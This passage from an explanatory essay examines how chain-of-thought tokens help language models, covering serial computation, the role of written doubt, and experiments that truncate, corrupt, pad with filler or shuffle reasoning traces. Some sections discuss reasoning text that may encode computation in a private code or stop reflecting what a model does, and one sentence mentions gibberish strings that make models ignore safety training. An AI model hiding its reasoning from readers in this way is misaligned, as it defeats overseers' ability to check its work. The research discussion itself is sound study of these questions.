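Unlike the hand-built networks, trained models do not carry out every step correctly. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. This bound is low for a short chain, but it reaches 100% for 1,000 steps with an error rate of 0.1% each. If the errors are independent, the model completes such a chain without error only 37% of the time. A model could therefore gain more from catching its own mistakes when the decomposition is longer.

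Written steps also make mistakes easier to catch. He and colleagues point out that a model can check a whole chain in one pass if each step follows from the input and a few earlier steps. In the cup example, a network can compare every line in parallel with the line before it and the instruction between them. If the chain skips a stretch of serial work, the network would have to redo that work to check it. Checking the final order alone is as hard as solving the problem, because a circuit that could recognize the right order could try every possible order in parallel and return the one that passes. A full check on serial tasks therefore depends on decomposition. Without it, there might still be a cruder sign of a mistake, such as two continuations being almost equally probable when the model wrote a line.

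Backtracking fits into the same theory without any such signal. Merrill and Sabharwal mention depth-first search as a way for a transformer to find whether one-way links lead from one point to another. The search follows a path until it reaches a dead end, then returns to the last junction and tries another branch. A trace of it would contain many reversals, but a fixed rule triggers each one when the search reaches a dead end. A model could also check every line routinely without such a signal, but one that had the signal and acted on it could save many tokens by checking only the doubtful lines.

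## Whether writing down doubt can add information

Kim and colleagues argue that written doubt can add information as well as save tokens. In their theory, once a solution has gone wrong, expressing doubt supplies information about the answer that further calculation does not. They also offer a proof that occasional doubts are enough to bring the model to an answer. This is the fullest theoretical statement of the self-monitoring explanation, so the proof's assumptions matter.

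### Steps that calculate and words that doubt

Kim and colleagues describe reasoning as a process in which a model changes its own beliefs by writing. Let Y be the answer and sₜ the question together with the first t tokens of reasoning. Given sₜ, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how spread out these probabilities are, and it is zero when one answer has all the probability. The information gained from token t is the fall in entropy:

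Δₜ = H(Y | sₜ₋₁) − H(Y | sₜ)

Procedural text carries out the task, for instance by multiplying two numbers or substituting a value. An expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?", gives a judgement about the calculation's reliability without advancing it. Kim and colleagues treat correction as a separate action that the model may take in response to what it has written, so their scheme resembles the division between monitoring and control.

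Procedural text can fail through what Kim and colleagues call silent divergence. In the bottle problem, the model wrongly writes that February has 28 days, then multiplies correctly using that number, so no line contradicts another. A model that makes only reactive corrections, their term for those prompted by an impossible result such as a negative length, would not catch this error. A proactive correction starts from doubt alone, before any error is visible.

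They count repetition, endless loops and incoherent statements among the silent failures, though an attentive reader could notice many of these. In one solution they print, the model is still restating the same identity at step 245. This failure is silent only in that no line exposes the original mistake. A model would need to read its own text to notice the loop, but would not need private information about its processing.

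### The proof and the assumption behind it

The theory has two assumptions. Assumption 5.1 is that once a solution has diverged, a procedural step yields substantial information about Y only if it exposes an overt error. Assumption 5.2 is that whenever the entropy is above some threshold η and the model writes an expression of doubt, the entropy falls by at least a fixed amount δ, whether or not an error has surfaced.

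Suppose also that, while the entropy is above η, each new token has a probability of at least ρ of being an expression of doubt. Proposition 5.3, in its formal version, then puts an upper limit on the expected number of tokens before the entropy reaches η:

(E[H₀] − η) / (ρδ)

Here E[H₀] is the expected entropy at the start. If suitable values of ρ and δ exist for every threshold, however low, the expected entropy approaches zero as the model keeps writing.

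Each token removes at least ρδ bits of entropy on average, so the limit on the number of tokens is the entropy to be removed divided by ρδ. For example, a model that starts with 2 bits and has a threshold of 0.1 bits must remove 1.9 bits. If one token in a hundred expresses doubt (ρ = 0.01) and each doubt removes 0.05 bits (δ = 0.05), the limit is 1.9 / 0.0005 = 3,800 tokens.

The formula contains a small mistake: it assumes that the entropy lands exactly on η, but the last doubt may take it well below. Suppose the entropy is 2 bits, the threshold is 1.9, and every token is a doubt that removes 1 bit. The model needs one token, but the formula gives a limit of 0.1 tokens. The argument supports a slightly looser limit, E[H₀] / (ρδ), which is 4,000 tokens in the earlier example. The claim that entropy approaches zero still holds after this correction.

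A larger problem is that the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. The proof never uses Assumption 5.1. It uses only Assumption 5.2 and an unstated assumption that no token ever raises the entropy. If every doubt removes a fixed amount of entropy and nothing adds any back, enough doubts will remove it all. The same proof would work for commas if we assumed that every comma removed δ bits. Taken literally, it also implies that a model that keeps doubting will become certain about any question, including questions nobody can answer. The conclusion therefore depends on Assumption 5.2, and whether that assumption is true depends on what H measures.

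### Why the model's own words contain no new evidence

In Claude Shannon's theory of information, entropy measures the uncertainty that remains for someone who can do any amount of calculation. By this definition, a mathematics problem has no uncertainty to remove, because the question fixes the answer. An ideal reasoner who knows the calendar would get 104,400 from the bottle problem at once. Assumption 5.2 then holds only vacuously, because the entropy is never above the threshold.

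Now take a question that leaves the answer open, such as whether a coin hidden under a cup shows heads or tails. The uncertainty is 1 bit. A model may write a thousand tokens about the coin, but it produces each token aₜ from the text so far and a random draw that has nothing to do with the coin. Once we know the earlier text, the new token tells us nothing more about Y:

P(Y | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) = P(Y | sₜ₋₁), and so I(Y; aₜ | sₜ₋₁) = 0

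I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The same argument applies to the model's unwritten doubts. Kim and colleagues use a hidden variable Zₜ to represent the model's internal assessment of its reasoning. The network computes Zₜ from the text, so in Shannon's sense Zₜ can't hold information about Y beyond what the text contains, although they suggest it may.

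Two papers on other subjects prove versions of this result. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) considers a program that must identify the misconception behind a pupil's wrong algebra answer. If the program sees nothing more from the pupil, its chain of thought adds no information about the misconception, however long it is. *ResidualAuth* (2026), which is about permissions for AI agents, extends the point to reflection passes and to sampling several answers from the same model.

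The network's parameters contain a great deal of knowledge, and someone without that knowledge can learn from a trace. The model has the same parameters before and after it writes a token, so its own trace gives it no new evidence. It can get new evidence if it can run a search or question the user. Kim and colleagues discuss this case in an appendix, where doubt serves mainly as a signal to seek outside information, but their proof concerns a model working alone.

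### Certainty and correctness

Assumption 5.2 has more content if H is the entropy of the model's own probabilities over possible answers. This entropy can certainly fall as the model writes, but it measures how confident the model is, regardless of whether the favoured answer is right. Four equally likely answers give 2 bits. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.24 bits, even if the answer with 0.97 is wrong. On this reading, Proposition 5.3 shows that a doubting model becomes certain, but not that its answer is correct.

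The assumption also fails to cover the cases that motivated the theory. After writing "28 days", a model may be almost sure of 100,800, so its entropy may already be below the threshold. A useful doubt would then have to raise the entropy. Suppose the model considers four answers, and its probabilities change as follows:

| Latest line of the trace | Probability of 100,800 (wrong) | Probability of 104,400 (right) | Answer entropy | −log₂ of the right answer's probability |
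|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3,600 × 28 = 100,800" | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.24 bits | 6.64 bits |
| "Wait, is that right?" | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.14 bits | 1.03 bits |
| "2024 … was a leap year" | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.24 bits | 0.04 bits |

The two remaining answers keep a probability of 0.01 each. Answer entropy is the same at the end as at the start, although the model has gone from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right. Only the last column shows the improvement. The line expressing doubt did the most to break the model's false confidence, and it raised the entropy by 0.9 bits, which the proof rules out.

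Expressions of doubt can raise uncertainty every time they occur, even when they track errors well. In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts, 10 contain a wrong day count, and the model writes "Wait" after 5 of those and after 9 of the 90 right counts. A reader who ignores the doubts gives each count a 10% chance of being wrong, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty. When "Wait" follows a count, the chance is 5 in 14, and the uncertainty doubles to 0.94 bits. When it doesn't, the uncertainty drops to 0.32 bits. The average over all attempts is 0.41 bits, so knowing whether the model expressed doubt is informative overall. By a standard result in information theory, this average cannot exceed the original uncertainty, but Assumption 5.2 requires uncertainty to fall every time the model expresses doubt.

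In *Think or Not?*, Yong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B for its answer after each paragraph of reasoning and measured the entropy over the options and the probability of the correct one. In traces that ended correctly, the entropy fell and the probability of the correct option rose. Entropy was already lower on these questions before the reasoning began than on those the model got wrong. On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems with two possible answers, entropy first rose and then fell, which contradicts an assumption of the proof.

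Kim and colleagues warn against relying on next-token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about what to write next. In two models without reasoning training, it fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions to competition problems. The same caution should apply to a theory in which success means low answer entropy.

### Information that a limited reader can use

The best repair is to drop the ideal reasoner. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define information relative to a reader with limited means. Let V be the set of prediction methods the reader is able to use. The reader's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve:

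H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over f in V, of the average of −log f[X](Y)

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that method f gives to the outcome that in fact occurs. The information usable by this reader is the reduction that X brings:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this measure is the same as Shannon's. For a limited reader, the two can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. By Shannon's measure, it contains as much information as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decode it. An ordinary reader can get almost no information from it, and decrypting it creates usable information without adding new evidence.

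Shannon's limit still holds for the whole process. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes it as a ceiling that extra computation can approach but not exceed. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing makes existing information more usable.

This definition fits reasoning tokens well if we take the limited reader to be a single forward pass. Suppose a model has to combine a thousand even rearrangements of five cups. The answer is one of 60 possible orders, so it carries about 5.9 bits. If the usual conjecture about shallow circuits is right, one pass of a network with too few layers can extract almost none of that information from the instructions alone. Once the model has written down the order after each instruction, one pass can read off all 5.9 bits. So the serial-depth theorems show how decomposition creates usable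 information.

Read this way, Assumption 5.2 could be true. It states that whenever a single pass leaves the answer uncertain, adding an expression of doubt makes the answer at least δ bits easier to predict from the text. The upper layers might compute that "28 days" is suspect, and the word "Wait" would make this result available to the first layer of the next pass. The doubt would then be a stored intermediate result, like 3,600. Decomposition and self-monitoring would share a mechanism and differ in what the stored result is about.

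A bare doubt can't store much information, though. If the model can only write "Wait" or leave it out, the choice conveys at most 1 bit, and it flags the line without giving the right number. In the bottle problem, the decisive fact is the leap year, which the model supplies in the next line. Doubt more plausibly lowers uncertainty within the next hundred tokens or so, provided the model then carries out a check. The gain then comes from the doubt and the check together. It also depends on the model's ability, since a model that never learnt how leap years work can't find the extra day by doubting its answer more often.

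To support Assumption 5.2, Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting a fixed phrase of doubt into failed solutions made some of them succeed. But the cueing explanation also predicts this result, and because the experimenters chose the phrase, it could not carry information about the model's internal state.

### Whether unwritten doubt is inert

Kim and colleagues give a further reason for a model to write down its doubts. They argue that unwritten uncertainty is "informationally inert" because each new token depends on the earlier tokens and not on the model's internal states. An analogy from Levy and colleagues seems to support this. A person is in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and their memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word. They lose anything they have not written, so an unwritten doubt cannot help them later.

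But a transformer retains more than this person does. When a later pass attends to an earlier position in the text, it reads the internal states that the network computed there, which don't change. It's as if the person, on rereading each word, had all the thoughts they had when they first read it. So a doubt that formed when the network processed "28 days" is available to later passes even if no word expresses it.

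Like any unwritten result, an unwritten doubt is available only to the layers above the one where it formed. Writing the doubt down therefore allows more processing of it, which may matter a great deal if the check takes many sequential operations. An unwritten doubt may still have an effect.

The strong claim also conflicts with the explanation it is meant to support. If a model writes "Wait" because of an internal doubt, that doubt must have influenced the choice of token before any word expressed it. The same internal state could have led the model to write 29 instead of 28, or to repeat the multiplication without comment. Counting expressions of doubt in the text would miss this kind of self-monitoring.

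The whiteboard analogy is less favorable to Kim and colleagues in another respect. The person in the room may write in abbreviations or a private code, and an observer who takes the words at face value may misread them. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the ones it has already written. Another program could add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 from everything it reads. Its record would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would work just as well, although every number in the record would be wrong if taken literally. A third program could write only every second number and recompute the rest.

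This is why they warn that a phrase of reconsideration may encode something else. By the same logic, a trace with no words of doubt might still encode uncertainty. The example shows only that this is possible. Language models learn from human text, in which "wait" usually comes before a change of mind, so the ordinary meaning is a reasonable first guess. Kim and colleagues and Levy and colleagues agree that written tokens carry the computation forward, but they differ on whether we can learn what the tokens do by reading them as English.

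### How much each step contributes

In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) tried to measure how much information each reasoning step contributes. They trained a second language model, the supervisor, to predict the correct final answer from the reasoning up to a given step. A step's information gain is the drop in the supervisor's average error when that step is added.

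They gave Llama-3-8B two whole numbers x and y below 100,000 and asked it for 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. It got 3x right 80% of the time, 2y 98% and the sum 42%, and the information gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027 respectively. The gain was close to zero at the sum, where most of the failures occurred. However, the gain was lower for 2y than for 3x even though the model got 2y right more often, so it does not simply measure accuracy.

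In another test, Ton and colleagues used solutions to school problems, with every multiplication deliberately wrong. Addition, division and subtraction each contributed about 1, while multiplication contributed 0.026. In solutions to competition problems that people had marked step by step, correct steps contributed 0.168 on average, incorrect steps 0.058, and steps rated neutral −0.011.

Ton and colleagues present the gain as mutual information, but x and y already determine 3x + 2y, so every gain in the first test would be zero by Shannon's definition. Their figures make more sense as estimates of the information the supervisor can use. Read this way, they support the decomposition explanation, because a correct intermediate result helps predict the final answer much more than a wrong one does.

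The experiments did not measure expressions of doubt separately. Ton and colleagues suggest that in a trace that corrects itself, their method would show little or negative gain along the wrong path and positive gain once the model has found a better one. If so, the gain would appear with the new calculation rather than with the "Wait" before it, which would contradict Assumption 5.2 as stated.

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the state of the last layer at each token with its state when the same model read the correct answer. As a stand-in for mutual information, they used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which measures how strongly two sets of vectors vary together. Its values are not in bits.

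When six reasoning models worked on MATH problems, the measure stayed fairly flat for most of a trace and rose sharply at a few points, which made up 0.5% to 5% of all tokens. Qian and colleagues found that the network's top-ranked word at these peaks was often "So", "Let", "Hmm" or "Wait". The corresponding models without reasoning training had lower values on average and weaker peaks, although the peaks of the 32-billion-parameter pair differed very little in height.

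The words at the peaks include both expressions of doubt and connectives, although these results are often used to argue that doubt is important. After removing punctuation and other tokens with little meaning, Qian and colleagues list fifteen words, of which only "Hmm", "Wait" and "Maybe" clearly express hesitation. "So", "Then", "Since" and "Therefore" mark the move from one step to the next, as we would expect from the decomposition explanation. When Qian and colleagues prevented models from writing the words found at peaks, accuracy on mathematics problems dropped, while blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect. That test blocked connectives and expressions of doubt together, so it doesn't show which mattered.

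The word "Wait" can't have caused the peak at its position, because the network computes the state there from the text before the word. This would fit a version of self-monitoring in which an internal signal prompts the doubt. But a high value indicates a connection with the correct answer, not a judgement that something has gone wrong. The network may simply have finished a useful calculation and be about to start a new sentence.

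Qian and colleagues also prove that the more information the internal states contain about the answer, the lower the limits on the model's error rate. For the upper limit, they assume that the model makes the best possible guess from those states. The theorem counts only the information each state adds to the earlier ones. The measured peaks don't exclude information already present in earlier states, so several of them could reflect the same information.

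Kim and colleagues applied the same measure to one competition problem, using Qwen3-8B-Base and a version of it trained on traces rich in doubt. Both models went wrong at first. The trained version wrote phrases such as "Wait, let me check", kept a high value and recovered, while a "Hmm" without such evaluation did not raise the value. The base model's value fell almost to zero, but its solution was the one that repeated an identity for hundreds of steps, so the low value may reflect the loop as much as the lack of doubt. One problem and two differently trained models are not enough to show that the words of doubt caused the difference.

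## Experiments that blank out, corrupt or replace the reasoning

Researchers can test more directly what reasoning text contributes by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. They have done this since 2022, at first with models that wrote only a few sentences before answering.

### Dots, equations and late reasoning

Wei and colleagues ran three such tests with LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B, each time by altering the worked examples in the prompt.

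In one test, the examples gave only an equation before the answer. For the bottle problem, a model that followed this pattern would write 12 × 60 × 5 × 29 and then its answer. Writing the equation helped on problems of one or two steps, but hardly at all on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues conclude that the GSM8K questions are too hard to turn into an equation without first reasoning in words. This result fits the decomposition explanation if working out which operations a question needs is one of the sub-tasks. It fits cueing equally well, because an equation leaves out phrases such as "February has" that make the right number likely.

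In another test, the model wrote dots, one for each character in the equation. Accuracy stayed about the same as with no reasoning. This is not very strong evidence against the extra-computation explanation, because the dots gave the network fewer additional passes than real reasoning would have. The equation for the bottle problem, for example, has fewer than 20 characters, while a worked solution takes several dozen tokens.

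The last test put the reasoning after the answer, and accuracy again stayed near the baseline. Wei and colleagues had considered whether a chain of thought merely cues the model to recall knowledge from its training. The prompt still contained worked solutions, so if reading them were enough, accuracy should have risen. The result therefore rules out cueing by the examples alone. But the cueing explanation is mainly about the words a model writes on the question it is answering, and in this test those words came too late to affect the answer.

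### Invalid examples and valid reasoning

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) put invalid reasoning in the prompt's examples. One example question is how many chocolates are left if Leah had 32, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version starts from the sister having 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

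The study tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems. It measured accuracy and how many of the intermediate numbers needed for the solution appeared in the model's output.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Needed numbers present in the model's text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | – | 15.4% |
| Correct reasoning | 43.9% | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.8% | 39.5% |
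| Correct reasoning in scrambled order | 25.2% | 23.1% |
| Reasoning unrelated to the question | 9.6% | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues report that examples with invalid reasoning preserve over 80% of the performance. They preserve 73% of the improvement over answers alone, or 24.1 of 33.1 percentage points.

The experimenters corrupted the examples in the prompt, but the model did not copy the corruption. When it reached the right answer, it almost always did so by valid steps of its own. The examples apparently cued the model to write a certain kind of text, and it could fill in sound steps from what it had learnt in training. The test doesn't show that the content of reasoning hardly matters, because it leaves open whether the model could have answered correctly after writing invalid steps itself.

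In the bottom row of the table, where the examples contained unrelated reasoning, the model seldom wrote the numbers it needed and did worse than with no reasoning at all. The additional text did not help, which counts against the extra-computation explanation. Across all the conditions, accuracy rose and fell with the share of the needed numbers that the model wrote, as decomposition predicts. However, a model that misunderstands a question will miss both the intermediate numbers and the answer, so the correlation alone does not prove that writing the numbers caused the correct answers.

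### Cutting and corrupting the model's own text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) altered reasoning that a model had written itself. The model, a 175-billion-parameter assistant, answered questions from eight multiple-choice tests, and the researchers collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. In one experiment, they cut every chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In another, a different model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

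The reliance scores below run from 0 to 1 and are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the experimenters cut or corrupted the chain.

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Reliance score, cutting | Reliance score, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
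| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When a mistake inserted into the reasoning changed 24% to 20%, the model used the wrong figure and got 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. The decomposition explanation predicts this kind of error when a number is corrupted.

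A model can rely on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. On LogiQA, the reasoning text considerably affected the answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made right answers wrong almost as often as it corrected wrong ones. On ARC Easy, the text had almost no effect on the answers.

The mistake scores are harder to interpret than the cutting scores. If the answer stays the same after an inserted mistake, the model may not have needed that step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it in the text that followed. Both cases get the same score, although only the first means that the reasoning did not affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues judged at least 80% of the inserted sentences to be plausible mistakes, so some may not have been mistakes.

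Reliance on reasoning also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, reliance fell as models grew and as the sums became easier. Decomposition can explain this, because a network that can do the whole task in one pass doesn't need to store intermediate results. The figures from 2023 are therefore weak evidence of how much today's models depend on their reasoning text for the same questions.

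Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, and the original model then continued from the reworded text. Accuracy barely changed on almost all tests, so the benefit does not depend on exact phrasing, and the wording is unlikely to contain a hidden code. In a similar earlier test by Wei and colleagues, three people independently wrote the prompt's examples, and one of them also wrote a terser version. Every version far outperformed direct answers. The reasoning could still help by cueing related facts, since a paraphrase about February will still make facts about February more likely.

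*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a possible flaw in corruption studies. A chain of thought often ends with a sentence such as "The answer is 39", and a model may copy the number from it. If an experimenter corrupts an early step but leaves that sentence in place, the model can answer correctly without using any of the steps, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that early steps don't matter. One of the paper's tests deletes the final sentence from GSM8K chains. Another uses 500 examples in which the steps are correct but the stated answer is wrong. For the bottle problem, the steps would lead to 104,400 and the final sentence might give 104,500, so the model's answer would indicate which it had used.

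Lanham and colleagues' mistake experiment is less vulnerable to this flaw, because the model rewrote everything after the mistake, including the stated answer. In the television example, the model ended the altered chain by naming option C, and may well have copied its final answer from there. But it named C because of the changed percentage, so the corrupted step still influenced the result.

### Filler of the same length

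A fair test of the extra-computation explanation has to remove the content of the reasoning but keep its length. Some studies remove both. For example, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model depended on the text of its reasoning, but it can't show whether the answer changed because the model lost the content or because it lost the computation.

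Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of ellipses of varying length, up to as many tokens as the longest of the 100 chains for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight tests and fell slightly on two, perhaps because such rows are rare in training data. Kshitij Sachan got the same result for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023). Extra forward passes alone did not explain why reasoning helped models of that period on ordinary questions.

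These models might have lacked only the training to use filler. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) looked for a task on which dots would work. In their main task, 3SUM, the model must decide whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first position and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second, and both sums end in 0.

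The network can solve this with dots because the work divides into independent parts. Four strings form six pairs. At one dot, a layer can add 10 and 73 to get 83, and the next layer can search the list for 27, the string that would complete the sum. The same layers handle the other pairs in parallel at the other dots. When the model has to answer, it uses attention to check whether there was a match at any dot.

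Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters on ten million examples. On lists of 12 strings, it scored 100% when it had dots as intermediate tokens. Without any intermediate tokens, it scored 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. On lists of six, it could learn the task with or without the dots.

To test whether the network was computing at the dots, one experiment froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original number. On easier problems that the model could solve directly, the dots made no such difference.

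### Why dots need special training

The model learnt to use the dots only when its training data also included written solutions. Half of its training examples contained dots, and the other half contained a solution that listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order. These solutions taught it a method that it could also carry out at the dots, without writing out the sums. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, the same as with no intermediate tokens. Similarly, Wies and colleagues found that a network learnt parity only if the training data included labels for the sub-tasks.

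Another kind of written solution also failed to teach models to make good use of filler dots. In these solutions, the model processed the second digits of three strings only if their first digits added up to zero, so each step depended on an earlier result. Of nine models trained on a mixture of these solutions and dots, eight gained nothing from the dots and the ninth made little use of them. Human explanations usually have this step-by-step form, which may be why models trained on human text did so badly with filler in 2023.

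Dots cannot add serial steps, however well the model is trained. The experimenter fixes them all in advance, so the network can process all their positions at once, layer by layer. In a 32-layer model, 100 dots add much parallel work, but the longest chain of dependent operations is still only 32 layers long. If the model instead writes 100 tokens and reads each one back, the chain can be about 3,200 layers long.

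Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer given any polynomial number of filler dots stays within TC⁰, so the dots should not help with arbitrarily long serial tasks such as rearranging the cups. Extra computation alone can therefore improve answers, but only through parallel work such as comparing many combinations of items.

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, had already trained models with filler on ordinary text. They added a "pause" token to the vocabulary and trained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, with pauses at random places. They then trained the models further on nine separate tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses between question and answer.

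The larger model improved on eight of the nine tasks. The biggest gain was 18% on SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a passage, followed by 8% on a test of common sense. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Adding pauses only in the later stage of training had mixed effects and lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Adding full stops to an ordinary model had no effect.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that pauses let a model do more computation in parallel, such as attending to more parts of a passage at once, whereas a chain of thought also lets it compute more steps in sequence. The large gain on SQuAD and the small one on GSM8K's multi-step mathematics problems fit that suggestion. The GSM8K result is weak evidence, though, because models this small gained nothing from written reasoning in Wei and colleagues' tests.

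### Filler in recent models

More recent models can use filler without pause tokens. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes tests in which models had to answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately, with no written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt also contained filler, such as a row of numbers counting upwards. If filler had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about four times in ten million. Many other recent models also improved, although a reader of the post reported no statistically significant gain with DeepSeek V3.

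The filler in these tests is part of the prompt, so the model does not generate it and cannot use it to record anything. As with the dots in 3SUM, the network can still compute something useful at the filler's positions. Filler placed before the question could not help in this way, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

Repeating the problem several times raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, the same gain as counting. This suggests that the extra positions mattered more for this model than what stood in them, and makes it less likely that the gain came from the wording used to introduce the filler. Repetition could have helped more than counting, because on a second reading the network processes the opening words of a problem with the final question already in view. Pfau and colleagues used this in a second task, where the key for decoding a list of numbers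 came at the end of the input. Small transformers scored 78.7% when they answered directly, 93.6% when the filler repeated the list, and 95.1% with written steps.

These results refute the general claim that language models cannot use filler, but the effect is modest. Filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. If written reasoning raised it to 95%, say, filler would provide about an eighth of that gain. Extra computation therefore seems to explain a small part of how reasoning tokens help on such problems. The share could be larger on tasks with many independent comparisons, and it should approach zero on long serial ones.

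### Training on the reasoning for a different problem

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) provides the most striking evidence against the view that reasoning steps help because of their meaning. It trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The reasoning text, or trace, came from A*, a standard search program. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. Each time it adds a cell to its list or finishes with one, it prints the cell's coordinates and both distances. Because the rules are exact, a program can check whether a trace is a valid A* search of the maze.

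Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces, so that each maze kept its own correct path but had the search record of another maze. They trained each model on 500,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 mazes of each kind.

| Mazes used in training | Reasoning used in training | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, caves made by a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
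| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Shuffled | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls, loops possible | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls, loops possible | Shuffled | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace when they solved a maze, yet they did as well as the other models or much better. Decomposition in its plain form can't explain this, because the search record of one maze doesn't contain intermediate results for another. The traces are also unlikely to hold useful information in a private code, because the training traces were unrelated to their mazes, and a model that imitated them would have learnt to write traces that carry no information about the maze.

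Extra computation is one possible explanation, since the traces are long and the model runs another pass for each token. Another is what the model learns in training. Shuffled traces still have the format of an A* search, and they show which cells are neighbours and how distances grow along a path. Learning to predict such text could teach a network about grids in general, and that knowledge would help even if the network made no use of the trace when solving a new maze. The main comparison can't separate these explanations because it lacks both a model trained on meaningless dots of the same length and a test in which a model trained on shuffled traces has to answer without writing one.

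Valmeekam and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that intermediate tokens work like an addition to the prompt. For a given task, some string may make a correct answer more probable, perhaps by making the task more like the training examples, even if the string means nothing to a human reader. They compare such strings to the gibberish that can make a model ignore its safety training. This is a cueing explanation in which the cues need not be relevant words. They call the idea speculative, and the maze experiments do not test it directly.

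### What the maze results imply for other models

The shuffled-trace result shows that a model can reach high accuracy without meaningful traces, but another of the study's results suggests that a model trained on meaningful traces does use them. When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy first fell as the shuffled proportion grew, then rose until it matched or exceeded the level for correct traces. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness. That would make sense if a model trained on correct traces learns to use them, a model trained on shuffled traces learns to disregard them, and a model trained on a mixture cannot distinguish the two. Reliance on the trace could also explain why the models trained on correct traces did worse on unfamiliar mazes, where an error in the search would carry over into the path.

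They also note that models trained on correct traces sometimes found a correct path after an invalid trace. A valid trace preceded 97.7% of correct paths in mazes without loops and 81.1% in mazes with random walls. They argue that both figures would be 100% if the trace determined the path. But their checker rejects a trace for a single illegal operation, and a trace with one error among hundreds of operations may still contain most of the information needed to find the path.

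Their reinforcement learning results are harder to reconcile with the idea that models depend on valid steps. They trained the models further with the same kind of reward that DeepSeek used, based only on correct answers. For the random-wall model trained on correct traces, the share of correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of those paths with a valid A* trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Something similar could happen to the reasoning text of commercial models, for which nobody has an exact checker.

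Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already learnt from ordinary text, and report largely consistent results. They say that intermediate tokens need not have an interpretable meaning, not that they never do. This is compatible with the television example from Lanham and colleagues, where a model trained on human text followed a corrupted percentage to a wrong answer. Whether a model uses the content of its reasoning seems to depend on whether that content was useful during training and whether the model could solve the problem without it.

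### Doubt in the altered texts

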